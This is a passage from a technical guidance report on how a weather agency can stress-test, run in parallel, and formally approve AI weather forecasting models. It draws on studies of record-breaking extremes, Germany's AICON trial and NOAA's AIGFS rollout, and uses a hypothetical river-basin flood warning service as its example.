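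For warnings, the agency should give the most weight to decision-based scores, because it knows what action it wants people to take. It should agree on a realistic range of costs with the people who act on the warnings, and approve the model only if it does better than the existing guidance across that range. It should also use standard scores to check for weaknesses that a few dozen events are too few to show. For routine forecasts, such as tomorrow's temperature, the agency should base its decision on standard scores, because users make too many different decisions for one set of costs to represent them. In both cases, it should publish its counts of hits, misses and false alarms, so that a dam operator or a hospital can repeat the calculation with its own costs.

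## Testing for extremes, unfamiliar conditions and missing data

The 40 events in the Tavra test each brought at least 100 mm of rain. They are weak evidence of how the model would perform in a storm that brings 250 mm, or when a file arrives damaged over the internet connection. An agency needs separate tests for these cases, because a model can pass every ordinary test and still fail in them.

### Why average scores miss the worst cases

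Extreme weather makes up very little of the data. Tropical cyclones cover only about 0.5% of the points in global climate simulations, according to *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026). If a model's errors doubled at those points and stayed the same elsewhere, its global average error would rise by roughly half a percent. The model also has few examples of such storms to learn from.

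A model trained to minimise squared error also learns to smooth its forecasts, because, as with the ten rain gauges, squared error favours a smooth forecast over one that puts a storm slightly in the wrong place. Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, measured the resulting loss of detail in wind forecasts. The smallest features that GraphCast reproduced with at least half their proper energy were about 320 km across after 12 hours and 1,130 km after ten days. For HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast, the figure stayed at about 110 km.

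The climate is also becoming less like the conditions in the training data. Hot records over land are now broken several times more often than they would be in a stable climate, according to research cited in *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026).

### AI models and record-breaking weather

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on weather more extreme than any in the historical data. For every land grid cell outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. They counted any value beyond these in the test years, 2018 and 2020, as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can produce many records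 because neighbouring cells count separately.

The team compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, and with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. Over all of 2020, the AI models beat HRES on wind at nearly all lead times, and all except Pangu-Weather beat it on temperature at most lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. The gap was largest at lead times of up to a few days, when most warnings go out.

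The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if something limited how far their forecasts could go beyond it. The models also predicted too few records and tended to miss the same ones, so agreement between two of them is little reassurance. HRES had much less bias, even though the AI models had the advantage of starting from ERA5, which uses observations from up to nine hours after the forecast's start time, compared with three hours for the analysis behind HRES.

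The study left out rainfall because of biases in ERA5, so it provides only indirect evidence about floods. It also tested single forecasts rather than ensembles. Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble because they are trained on the same data, and advised running physics-based and AI models side by side. The team is now testing AI ensembles, according to Physics World.

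### Later studies and newer models

Several later studies dispute what these results mean. Scoring only the days when an extreme happened rewards forecasts that exaggerate, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose that on a certain kind of day the temperature is equally likely to reach 36, 38 or 40 °C, and the old record is 39 °C. The single forecast with the lowest squared error is 38 °C, which is 2 °C too low on every record day. A model that always predicted 40 °C would be exactly right on the record days but worse on average. Zhang's team knew of the problem and added measures that count false alarms, and HRES still did better on those.

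Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, applied an identical statistical correction to HRES and the same three AI models. The correction turned each forecast into probabilities, much as in the African rainfall study. GraphCast then beat HRES on monthly records for every variable and lead time tested, including 24-hour rainfall. The AI forecasts therefore contained useful information about records even when the raw numbers were too low. A forecaster who knows that temperatures have often reached 40 °C after a forecast of 37 °C can still issue a warning. But the team fitted the correction to the same data it used to score the forecasts, so the result is a best case.

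The choice of reference data can also affect which model scores best. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, using forecasts for two days ahead. On heat and cold records, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when the team used ERA5 as the truth, but HRES had the smallest errors when the team used ECMWF's operational analysis. On wind records, HRES did better with either reference.

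AI ensembles have since reversed the result for heat. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared Google DeepMind's GenCast and FGN with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were higher than every member of the physics-based ensemble had predicted. The share was 11–21% for GenCast and 9–17% for FGN. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's share to 9–16%, so an agency could get much of this gain without AI. The AI ensembles still scored better when false alarms were also counted. All the ensembles did worse against measurements from weather stations, where about half of the records were higher than any AI ensemble member had predicted.

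There is less evidence for the largest records and for other hazards. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on weather from 2022. Two days ahead, all four beat the physics-based ensemble on record heat, by 18–34%, and on record cold, by 34–41%. Three of the four also did better on record wind, but two of those three lost their advantage at longer lead times when the wind broke the record by a wide margin. In the only 28 cases where heat passed the old record by at least two local standard deviations, FGN's error was 18% larger than the physics-based ensemble's. However, the physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times too often, which makes it look more accurate when only the cases where the heat occurred are counted.

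Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN forecast the locations of about 90% of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025 more accurately than the physics-based ensemble did. Both FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds.

On this evidence, an agency has good reason to use an AI ensemble for record heat and weaker reason to use one for record wind. None of these ensemble studies tested record rainfall or included Google's newer WeatherNext 3, so the Tavra service would have to do its own testing.

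### Withholding the largest events

The most direct way to test whether a model can predict unprecedented events is to remove the largest storms from its training data, retrain it, and check whether it still predicts them. An agency can do this if it trains its own model. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment like this with FourCastNet, whose forecasts of tropical cyclones improved substantially when the training data included such storms.

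Most agencies cannot retrain a global model, but they can test it on large events that happened after its training ended. They can also withhold events when fitting their own additions, such as a local correction or a warning threshold. They should withhold whole storms, including the days around them. Kelp, Arzani and colleagues (2026) warn in *Strategic Governance of AI Models in Earth Science* that a random split puts test samples close to training samples and makes a model look better than it is.

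The Tavra service could set aside its five largest storms, choose its threshold using the others, then run the model on those five. It should record whether each forecast passed 100 mm and how far it fell short of the actual rainfall. A model that predicts 120 mm for a 250 mm storm would still trigger the warning, but the district officers might open too few shelters.

### Changing one input

Engineers can also change one input by a known amount, run the forecast again, and check whether the result changes as physics would suggest. They should write down the change they expect before they rerun the forecast.

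Hu, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry*, tested a version of Microsoft's Aurora that forecasts air pollution. They added 5 parts per billion (ppb) of each of two nitrogen oxides everywhere in the starting data, and repeated the test from starting dates across a whole year. One of these gases, nitric oxide, destroys ozone, so ozone should fall in many places. After 12 hours, the median surface ozone level was 6.1 ppb lower than in the unchanged forecast, which is plausible, but some predicted concentrations were below zero, which is impossible. After three days, the median was 0.5 ppb higher than in the unchanged forecast, and the team could not tell whether the model was imitating chemistry or treating the added gas as a continuing source of pollution.

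A model can respond plausibly without having learned the right process. When the team added only 0.5 ppb, Aurora's predicted ozone rose over parts of South America, central Africa and Southeast Asia. This fits the chemistry of regions where plants give off reactive gases. But Aurora has no data on those gases, so it may have learned only where such regions are.

For the Tavra, engineers could add 10% to the humidity of the air flowing towards the basin before a storm and check that the rainfall forecast goes up. They should start with changes that the weather could produce, because a strange forecast proves little if it comes from a state that never occurs in nature.

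### Checking that variables fit together

An agency can use software to detect some faults from the output alone, such as negative rainfall, a dew point above the air temperature, or a 24-hour total smaller than one of the six-hour totals within it. These checks take almost no computing time and can run on every forecast.

Kasteleyn and colleagues offer nine more demanding checks as free software and have applied them to forecasts for 2020. One compares a forecast's winds with those its pressure pattern should produce. FuXi's excess error here grew from 5 metres per second after 12 hours to 29 after ten days, by which time its winds were largely inconsistent with its pressures. Another check tracks the total water in the atmosphere. Over ten days, Pangu-Weather lost 0.27% a day relative to ERA5 and GraphCast gained 0.18%. NeuralGCM, which includes physical equations, gained only 0.02%.

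The physics-based model HRES also lost 0.10% a day, so a physics-based model does not automatically pass. An agency should run the same checks on its existing guidance and judge the AI model against the results. It should concentrate on the lead times it uses, because FuXi's winds on day ten are irrelevant to a 24-hour flood warning.

### Missing, damaged and repeated inputs

Most AI weather models start from an analysis, so losing a satellite affects them only indirectly. The centre that makes the analysis can measure the effect with a data denial experiment, which means rebuilding past analyses without the satellite and rerunning the forecasts. An agency that downloads the analysis can ask the centre for results from such experiments. If a nowcasting tool uses radar data directly, the agency's own engineers can test it by removing one radar at a time.

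Any agency can test the effect of a delay by rerunning past forecasts from older analyses. Suppose the Tavra model catches 28 of the 40 events when the analysis is six hours old but only 20 when it is 12 hours old. The existing guidance caught 24, so this result would be a reason to tighten the limit in the draft CONOPS, which allows runs from analyses up to 12 hours old.

Damaged data are more dangerous than missing data, because a neural network will turn almost any input of the right size into a forecast that may look normal. Engineers can test for this by damaging copies of real files on a test system disconnected from the public warning system.

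| Damage | Acceptable response |
|---|---|
| Yesterday's data with today's date | The software compares the file with the previous one and rejects it |
| Temperatures in Celsius instead of kelvin | A range check stops the run |
| A map turned upside down | A comparison with known mountain heights stops the run |
| Missing values over the ocean upstream | The run stops, or the forecaster sees a clear warning |
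| Temperatures 3 °C too high over one region | The software may not notice, so the forecaster needs an independent model for comparison |

To design these checks, the agency needs to know which units the model expects, how it treats missing values and how it rescales its inputs. Kelp and colleagues say developers rarely release these details, so the agency should ask for them before signing a contract.

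Finally, engineers should run the same forecast more than once. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences can grow as the forecast goes on. Ensembles also use random numbers, so engineers need to fix the random number generator's starting value before comparing runs. The results do not have to match exactly, but the same storms should pass the warning threshold each time. The service could check this by running 20 past storms three times each on both the main and the backup computer. If a storm comes out at 98 mm in one run and 102 mm in another, forecasters should know that a 4 mm difference is not meaningful.

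### Forecast skill and physical reliability

Kelp and colleagues argue that forecast skill is different from physical reliability and that existing benchmarks measure only skill. Their main example is ground-level ozone. Ozone tends to rise with temperature, so a model can predict it well by following the temperature. If wildfire smoke or a change in emissions alters that relationship, the forecast fails, and good scores from earlier years would not have revealed the weakness.

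In its developers' tests, Aurora matched or beat the conventional European air pollution forecast on 76% of targets. Yet Hu and colleagues found that its predictions of ozone and nitrogen oxides were often inconsistent with each other. After fires broke out in Galicia, Spain, in July 2022, the conventional forecast showed a plume of carbon monoxide from the smoke moving north for two days, while Aurora's forecast had smoothed much of it away within 24 hours. This comparison was with another model rather than with measurements, but air quality warnings are meant for local peaks like this one.

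Kelp's team wants developers to publish the results of physical tests, such as whether a model conserves mass to within a stated tolerance. Some researchers already run such tests. *Atmospheric Chemistry-Climate Modeling with an AI Foundation Model*, a 2026 paper on another version of Aurora, evaluated physical consistency after training because the training did not impose the laws of chemistry.

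The opposing view is that users need accurate forecasts of cases the model has not seen, however it produces them. A district officer who needs to know whether the river will flood is better served by a correct forecast, even if the model reached it for poor reasons, than by a well-reasoned but wrong one. Wessel and colleagues accept that AI models may have trouble beyond their training data, but found that this does not currently make their probability forecasts of record heat worse than those of the physics-based ensemble. Physical consistency does not guarantee accuracy. In the cyclone tests by Chalumeau and colleagues, FGN and GenCast kept a realistic relationship between wind and pressure but made the storms too weak. A model can also be useful without having learned the physics. The chemistry model in *Enabling joint chemical and meteorological data assimilation with an atmospheric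 foundation model* (2026) has probably learned only which chemical and weather conditions occur together, yet sparse measurements of one gas improved its estimates of another.

The opposing view is right when an agency has enough unseen cases of the hazard it warns about, as it usually does for ordinary heatwaves. But it has no such cases for a flood larger than any on record, and physical tests are among the few sources of evidence available beforehand. An agency should therefore approve a model on its forecast skill and use physical tests to decide how far that approval extends. If a model fails a physical test, the agency should then look for past cases in which the fault would have changed a warning.

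### What a clean record can prove

A model that has never failed in testing may still fail fairly often. Suppose its true failure rate is p. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation is too pessimistic for very small samples but accurate for larger ones.

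| Cases without a failure | 3/n | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 20 | 15% | 14% |
| 40 | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

Even if the Tavra model forecast more than 100 mm in all five withheld storms, it could still miss almost half of such storms in the long run. To show a miss rate below 1%, the service would need 300 events in a row without a miss, which would take about 38 years at eight events a year. A single miss in n events raises the upper limit on the miss rate to about 4.7/n.

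The rule requires independent cases. If the 40 heavy-rain events came from only 20 storm systems, n is closer to 20 and the limit is about 15%. The 162,751 heat records aren't independent either, so their total can't be used as n. The cases must also resemble those the agency will face. If a system correctly rejects all 60 damaged files in a test, the 5% limit applies only to the kinds of damage the engineers thought of.

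### Turning results into operating limits

Test results protect the public only if forecasters act on them. A written limit should name a condition the forecaster can recognise during a shift and the action to take. "Use with caution in extreme weather" names neither. The table gives invented results for the Tavra model and limits that could follow from them.

| Test result | Written limit |
|---|---|
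| Forecasts for the five largest storms were 30–50% too low | Treat any forecast above 100 mm as a minimum, and do not use it to estimate how many shelters to open |
| The model caught 20 events instead of 28 when the analysis was 12 hours old | Ignore any run that started from an analysis more than six hours old |
| Extra humidity did not increase rainfall in the upper district | In the upper district, give no weight to a forecast of little rain |
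| The software accepted yesterday's data with today's date | Do not use the model until engineers have added a check and repeated the test |
| Repeated runs differed by up to 4 mm | Treat forecasts of 96 to 104 mm as borderline and compare them with the other guidance |

Software should enforce limits where it can, for example by hiding a run that started from an old analysis, so that forecasters have less to remember on a busy night. The same list should include known faults from other sources, such as the weak cyclones and false coastal rain in forecasts from Germany's AICON.

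Each limit should be recorded with the date, the model version and the test it came from. The head of forecasting can then relax it when a new version passes the same test. Untested conditions need a limit too. The Tavra service has no test cases for tropical cyclones, so its forecasters continue to ignore the model when a cyclone approaches.

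## Running the system in parallel and approving it for use

The written limits for the Tavra model help only if its forecasts arrive on time and forecasters remember the limits on a busy shift. Tests on past data can't show whether either will happen. An agency therefore needs a parallel run, in which the new system makes forecasts in real time while the agency keeps using the existing one. After the run, someone has to decide formally whether to use the new system.

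### What past data leave out

A hindcast starts from a complete archived file. In real time, the analysis may arrive late or with observations missing, and the computer may still be running another job. If the Tavra run isn't ready for the 06:00 decision, the duty forecaster can't use it, however accurate it is.

Hindcasts also don't involve the forecasters, who have to learn the model's recurring errors, such as putting rain on the wrong side of a ridge. They learn mostly by comparing its forecasts with weather they have watched, though training helps. In November 2025 ECMWF ran webinars for working forecasters on its AI models, and *what you need to be aware of when using ECMWF’s ML models* (Plumridge and Haiden, 2025) covered the models' known issues and verification. ECMWF also keeps public lists of forecasting issues for AIFS Single and AIFS ENS. An agency that borrows a model can start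 from a list like this and add the faults it finds locally.

The US National Weather Service has its staff test new systems in a simulated setting first, then at a representative sample of field offices. Such a sample should include an office with only one person on duty at night, because a tool that takes ten minutes to consult may work well at headquarters but go unused by someone working alone.

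### How Germany tested AICON

Deutscher Wetterdienst's trial of AICON is one of the best documented. Göcke, Jacob and colleagues (*AICON*, 2026) describe two stages. On 2 September 2025 AICON entered "technical operations", meaning it ran around the clock in the production system but was not yet an official forecast product. On 2 March 2026 it entered full operational use, and its forecasts became part of the basis for German weather warnings.

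Before the trial, engineers rewrote the code that runs the trained model and left out features they did not need. A second person reviewed most code changes, a practice known as the four-eyes principle. Such review can catch a wrong unit or a swapped variable, which might otherwise produce a believable but false forecast. A smaller agency that can't review everything should at least review the code that reads the input and writes the output.

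The engineers then packed the model and all the software it depends on into a container, a package that runs the same way on different computers. Without a container, a routine update to a shared software library could change the forecasts even if the model itself was unchanged. AICON was the first system in the service's forecasting chain to use containers, and the service is now considering them for its conventional models.

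Conventional forecast models normally give the same numbers, down to the last digit, when engineers rerun them on the same data. Deutscher Wetterdienst gave up this bit-for-bit reproducibility for AICON because the team decided that the benefit did not justify the very large amount of computing needed to remove the small differences between runs.

The loss matters most after a bad forecast, when an investigator reruns the model and gets a slightly different result. An agency that makes the same choice should archive each forecast with its input files and container version, so that investigators can examine what forecasters saw.

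The service also arranged backup hardware, spare computing capacity to absorb delays, and troubleshooting instructions for the operators on shift. These are ordinary requirements for any forecast model, but an AI team with a research background may never have had to meet them.

#### Scores against the conventional model

The main scores cover March 2025 to February 2026. The team used hindcasts for the months before September and real-time forecasts from September on, all from the same version of AICON. They compared AICON with ICON, the service's physics-based model, at the same horizontal resolution. AICON starts from ICON's analysis, so differences in the scores come mostly from the models themselves.

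| What the team compared | AICON's result against ICON |
|---|---|
| Most surface variables, first few days | Better, especially in summer |
| Surface pressure, beyond about two days | Worse |
| Upper-air temperature and wind speed | Some improvement in summer, weaker in winter |
| Height of pressure levels in the atmosphere | Worse, especially in winter |
| 24-hour rainfall, first two days | Better at every rainfall threshold tested |
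| Consistency from one run to the next | Better, in a separate test from April 2026 |

A forecast is easier to act on when it changes little from one run to the next, because district officers don't want to open shelters in the morning and close them at noon. But a model can be consistently wrong, so consistency should count for less than accuracy.

#### What the forecasters found

Forecasters compared AICON with ICON and other models almost every day during the trial. They looked mainly at rain, temperature, wind and pressure over Germany and central Europe, up to three days ahead. They found AICON about as good as ICON and useful in daily work. It often reproduced local peaks in rainfall, though it sometimes exaggerated the influence of mountains. It handled rain along weather fronts better than showers and thunderstorms, and it tended to underpredict strong wind.

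The forecasters used no quantitative measures, so Göcke and colleagues report these findings without counts. Readers can't tell whether AICON underpredicted strong wind in one storm in ten or eight in ten.

A short daily form would have provided the numbers. Suppose forecasters rated the AI model better than the existing one on 50 days, worse on 30 and the same on 100. If the two models were equally good and the days were independent, a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would occur about 3% of the time. At two minutes a day, the form would take six hours of staff time over the 180-day trial. Forecasters could also use it to record whether the AI forecast would have changed a warning, which matters more.

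The trial also ran from September to March, so it missed the German summer, the main season for thunderstorms. Hindcasts provided scores for the summer, but when the service approved AICON, forecasters had not yet worked with it through that season.

### Approving a model with known faults

AICON has several known faults. It makes tropical cyclones too weak and underpredicts strong wind. About 72 hours into a forecast, it also starts to produce false heavy rain along coasts, always at the same grid points, and more points are affected as the forecast goes on.

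Typhoon Sinlaku, a category 5 storm in the western Pacific, illustrated the cyclone problem in April 2026, about a month after the approval. AICON predicted the track better than ICON in forecasts from 9 and 10 April, when the storm was still fairly weak. As Sinlaku intensified over the next two days, AICON lost this advantage, and part of its track from 12 April lay outside the range of ICON's ensemble. Both models underestimated the typhoon's strength, AICON more than ICON.

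There was still a good case for approval. AICON runs alongside ICON, so forecasters can compare the two. Typhoons have little effect on German warnings, and the false rain appears only beyond the three days that forecasters mainly assessed. Underpredicted wind is more serious, because winter storms are a common reason for warnings in Germany. Forecasters can allow for it if they remember to check ICON.

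Fixing one fault can also make another worse. The team trained a coarser version of AICON, with a 52 km grid, on sequences of eight forecast steps covering 24 hours. This version had a lower root-mean-square error than ICON for most upper-air variables in the northern hemisphere and the tropics. However, training on longer sequences weakened features smaller than about 1,000 km, so the team trained the final model on single three-hour steps to keep more detail. An agency that approved models on average error alone might have chosen the blurrier version.

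The best argument against the approval is that AICON's forecasts also go to people who did not test it. The service publishes them as open data, so an island weather service could download them during a cyclone without knowing about the weak winds. The false coastal rain also has no confirmed cause, and Göcke's team could not rule out that the same instability affects other variables. ECMWF fixed a similar problem in an early version of AIFS by giving soil moisture less weight in training, so the same change is a likely remedy.

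Approving AICON was reasonable for forecasters in central Europe who use it beside ICON for forecasts up to three days ahead. Approval would have been safer if written limits on using AICON for cyclones, strong wind and coastal rain had been published with the data. Göcke's team mention no such formal limits, and their detailed account is dated August 2026, nearly six months after the approval.

### NOAA's route for AIGFS

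NOAA ran its AI models in real time for longer before launch. Its *Change Log* dates the first global demonstrations, part of Project EAGLE, to May 2025. NOAA planned to monitor the AI models' performance and compare it with that of its other models. AIGFS entered service on 17 December, about seven months later.

The internal evaluation was well advanced by 22 October, when Wang and colleagues were due to present AIGFS at an online forum. In their summary for the talk, they acknowledged that the model was weak on cyclone intensity, and they expected a more comprehensive review within weeks. NOAA therefore approved AIGFS with a known fault, as Germany did with AICON, but NOAA had published detailed results before the launch.

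The official announcement came in service change notice 25-89, according to the weather software maker LuckGrib. A service change notice lists what will change, when, and whom to contact. The National Weather Service issued its notice for the upgrade to version 1.1 at 3:20 p.m. Eastern time on 27 July 2026. The first upgraded run had a nominal start time of 8 a.m. that day, so anyone who relied on this notice had no chance to prepare.

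NOAA does not appear to have published a call for comments on AIGFS or dates for a public evaluation, though it has invited comments on other changes. The National Weather Service's *Soliciting Comments on the Proposed Upgrade of the National Blend of Models* (2025) gave users just over four months to comment on the proposed upgrade of a system that combines many models. The National Weather Service's *Soliciting Public Comments through May 15, 2026 on the Proposed Upgrade* (2026) gave them 30 days to comment on the proposed upgrade of AIGFS's physics-based counterpart.

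The National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP), the part of the weather service that runs its models, also has a general process for putting models into operation. Developers test and validate a model, then a separate operations team installs it. According to NCEP, that team checks that the package contains only the changes the developers described and that it takes no more time or computing power than they said.

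NCEP's *Model Implementation Process* makes the directors of NCEP, its operations team and its modelling centre responsible for accepting the implementation plan. NCEP's *Perform Test and Evaluation* calls for an explicit statement that final testing is complete and a document describing the effect on users. An agency with no such statement can move from a trial to routine use without anyone having decided to.

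### Public comment under procedure 10-102

For most other new products, the weather service follows an instruction numbered 10-102, the National Weather Service's *Products and Services Change Management* (2024). It separates early prototypes from experimental products, which are ready for the public to try:

1. *Prototype.* Developers may show it to outsiders for up to six months, longer with special approval. A label tells people not to rely on it for operational decisions.
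2. *Experimental product.* The public can use a labelled version and comment on it, normally for between 30 days and one year.
3. *Evaluation.* The office that proposed the product has 90 days to assess the science and the comments and recommend what to do.
4. *Vote.* A team for the relevant service, such as tropical or severe weather, votes on the recommendation. Its voting members come from headquarters, the regions and the national centres. The staff union advises but does not vote.
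5. *Signature.* The director of the office responsible for forecast services signs for a national product.
6. *Notice.* Users get at least 30 days' warning before the product becomes operational.

The team can recommend making the product operational, discontinuing it, or opening another comment period. Another period is suitable if the first had too few representative cases, as could easily happen with a flood product in a dry year. Some comment periods are long enough to reduce this risk. The National Weather Service's *Soliciting Comments on the new Experimental High Seas Gridded Forecasts* (2025) set a comment period from December to the end of September, which included winter storms and much of the Atlantic hurricane season.

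New NCEP models go to a senior council for approval instead of to the service teams. The instruction still makes them subject to public comment, so users could have expected a call for comments on AIGFS.

An experimental warning is harder to test in public because people might act on it or learn to ignore real warnings. The instruction therefore lets an office publish a description of the warning with examples instead. The Tavra service could show district officers what the new warnings would have looked like in ten past storms and ask what they would have done.

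Under Procedure 10-102, one round of review would last 53 working days, or nearly 11 weeks, if every reviewer took the full time suggested for a routine decision. Reviews take place before each stage, and the comment period adds more time. This is acceptable for a new kind of public forecast but too slow for every update of an AI model. In an emergency, the instruction allows an office to send out information in an unofficial form to protect life and property. To continue afterwards, the office must start following the normal procedure within 30 days of the end of the emergency.

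Public comments can show that people misread a map or receive it too late, but they are weak evidence of accuracy because few users keep records of forecasts. The public never sees the Tavra model, so the service can collect comments from forecasters, the flood centre and district officers instead.

### Shared trials in China and Europe

Agencies can save work by testing many models together. The Star's *Huawei’s AI weather model among top performers in China tests*, a Bloomberg report from June 2025, describes a Chinese trial of 14 models. The China Meteorological Administration updated the models' scores daily and published detailed reports monthly. The best models would get priority for use in provincial weather bureaus and for access to official data.

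The rankings changed a lot within a few months. Huawei's Pangu-Weather rose from seventh in January 2025 to second in May. The change could reflect improvements to the model, different weather or both, so an agency should not choose a model on one month's ranking. The rewards also give developers a reason to tune their models to the scored variables, such as temperature, wind speed and humidity, but other variables may matter more for a local warning.

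China launched a second demonstration programme for AI weather forecasting models on 29 April 2026. According to WMO's *The 2nd AI Meteorological Forecasting Model Demonstration Program of CMA launched* (2026), the programme will use a standard evaluation system for forecasts on all time scales and aims to move models into operations faster.

ECMWF's AI Weather Quest is a shared real-time test for forecasts several weeks or more ahead. *Forecasting the Future* (Jean, Pappenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an open, standard way to evaluate such models, with weather services, researchers and companies taking part. Testing in real time largely prevents data leakage, because nobody can train a model on weather that has not happened yet. For forecasts of the next few hours, a WMO pilot project compares AI nowcasts and explores how to deliver them in real time.

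These programmes are a good way to make a shortlist. They do not test an agency's own internet connection, warning thresholds or night shift, so the agency still needs its own parallel run. The Tavra service also learns little about rain in the next 24 hours from the Quest's results.

### How long a trial should last

In the Tavra hindcasts, 40 heavy-rain events occurred in 1,000 days. A six-month trial would therefore include about seven:

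182 days × 40 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 7.3 events

All 1,000 days were in the rainy season. A trial that began at the start of the dry season could last five months and include no events.

Seven events are too few to judge how well the model detects heavy rain. Suppose the model had to catch at least four of the seven to be approved. If it catches 70% of events in the long run, as it did in the hindcasts, it would still fail this test about 13% of the time. If a hidden fault had reduced its long-run hit rate to 40%, it would pass about 29% of the time.

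Six months is long enough to test whether forecasts arrive on time. Two runs a day would produce about 365 deliveries, and if none were late, the rule of three would put the long-run share of late runs below about 1%. At the hindcast rate, the AI model would also give about 11 false alarms, enough for forecasters to start recognising the situations that cause them. The main purpose of a parallel run is therefore to test deliveries and how forecasters work with the model, while the hindcasts provide most of the evidence on accuracy.

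The service has four ways to deal with the shortage of storms:

- *A longer trial.* Collecting 40 events would take about five years, and a newer model would probably have replaced this one by then. Delay also has a cost. On the hindcast figures, each season without the model means about 0.8 more missed events, though also about five fewer false alarms.
- *More regions.* Three similar basins would provide about 24 events a season. If each storm reached two of the basins on average, those events would come from only 12 storms.
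- *Replays of past events.* Forecasters work through old storms at normal speed, with each file appearing when it would have arrived at the time.
- *Limited approval.* Forecasters start using the model for a narrow purpose, and the approval expires on a fixed date unless the agency renews it.

Forecasters will remember a famous flood, so the organisers of a replay can hide the date and choose less well-known storms. They can mix in ordinary days so that nobody expects heavy rain on every shift. Replays can also include faults that may not occur during the trial, such as a lost connection in the middle of a storm.

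For the Tavra, a sensible plan would be one full rainy season of parallel running, ten replayed shifts and then limited approval. A model that only predicts tomorrow's temperature needs less testing, since every day provides a useful case. Software that sends warnings automatically needs more testing, because no forecaster will catch its mistakes. The agency could first run it for a full season with alerts going only to staff.

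#### Whether forecasters may use the output during the trial

If forecasters see the AI output before they decide, the service can no longer tell what they would have done without it. But withholding the output entirely prevents them from learning how the model tends to perform, and they may miss a storm that it predicted correctly.

The service can avoid most of this by asking forecasters to record a decision based on the existing guidance before they open the AI forecast. They then note whether the AI forecast would change that decision. This takes a few more minutes and gives the service a fair comparison for every shift.

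A forecaster who sees signs of a dangerous storm in the AI output during the trial should not have to ignore them. The rules can allow the forecaster to check the satellite images and gauges again or call a senior colleague. Any official warning would still be based on the approved sources.

### The approval meeting

An agency should hold the approval meeting soon after the trial, while staff still remember the details, and send out the evidence at least a week beforehand.

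| Evidence | What the group needs to find out |
|---|---|
| Legal note and concept of operations | Does the proposed use still match what the agency tested? |
| Hindcast results | Did the model meet the pass marks that the agency set in advance? |
| Stress tests and written limits | Under which conditions should forecasters ignore it? |
| Trial log | How many runs were late, and did this happen during storms? |
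| Forecasters' daily forms | Would the model have improved or worsened actual warnings? |
| Procedures and budget | Can the night shift handle a failure, and is there money to keep the system running? |

The voters should include people the decision will affect. For the Tavra, the voters could be a night forecaster, the engineer on call, a verification specialist from outside the project, someone from the flood centre and a district officer. The developers attend to answer questions but do not vote. The head of forecasting, who is responsible for the system, makes the final decision and signs it. If that decision goes against the vote, the record should explain why.

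The US National Weather Service's *Operational Test and Evaluation Process* (2007) replaced consensus with a simple majority in the groups that review tests of the agency's operational systems. It also gave the staff union's representative a vote. The National Weather Service (2020) added a role for an information security officer when it updated its instruction on system tests.

Requiring consensus to approve a system gives everyone involved a veto. A lone forecaster who has noticed a real problem can then stop the approval, but one sceptic can also block a useful system. A majority vote is quicker, and the agency can keep much of the protection of a veto by recording any objection in writing and requiring the person who signs the approval to answer it.

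The agency can approve the system, approve it with limits, extend the trial or reject the system. Approval with limits will often be the right decision for an AI model, because its performance varies so much between hazards and regions. The limits have to be specific and should have an expiry date. Otherwise, limits meant to be temporary can remain for years, or staff can gradually stop observing them.

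Suppose the Tavra service raised the model's threshold to 110 mm based on its hindcasts, then ran a trial through a full 200-day rainy season that had eight heavy-rain events.

| | Existing guidance | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Events caught | 5 | 6 |
| Events missed | 3 | 2 |
| False alarms | 7 | 11 |
| Cost, at $100,000 per warning and $2 million per miss | $7.2 million | $5.7 million |

The AI model stayed within the limit of two false alarms per hit and cost less overall than the existing guidance. But one more missed storm would have raised its cost to $7.6 million, more than that of the existing guidance. The result therefore adds only a little support to the hindcasts.

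The delivery log shows a more serious problem, which is that runs were late far more often on heavy-rain days, when forecasts mattered most. Nine of the 400 runs arrived late, and four of those were among the 16 due on the eight heavy-rain days. A quarter of the runs were late on those days, compared with 1.3% on all other days. The internet connection probably failed in the same storms that the model was supposed to predict.

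The group votes four to one for approval with limits. The night forecaster objects that the late runs make the model unreliable when it is most needed, and the head of forecasting answers by making a second connection a condition of use. The signed decision reads:

1. Forecasters may use version 1.0 as guidance for 24-hour rainfall warnings in all three districts, once a second internet connection is working.
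2. They follow the limits in the concept of operations and those from the stress tests, with the borderline range adjusted to the new threshold.
3. The approval covers only this version and its current source of input data.
4. It expires after the next rainy season, when the group will review the results.

Before the model goes live, engineers should practise switching it off. *NCO Planning Overview for EMC Gathering* (Kyger, 2007) recommended making the move from parallel running to operations automatic and reversible, and testing every other system that uses the model's output. The Tavra engineers could remove the AI forecast from the forecasters' screens during a quiet shift, check that everything else still works, and time how long it takes to restore the forecast.

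## Operating procedures, monitoring and model updates

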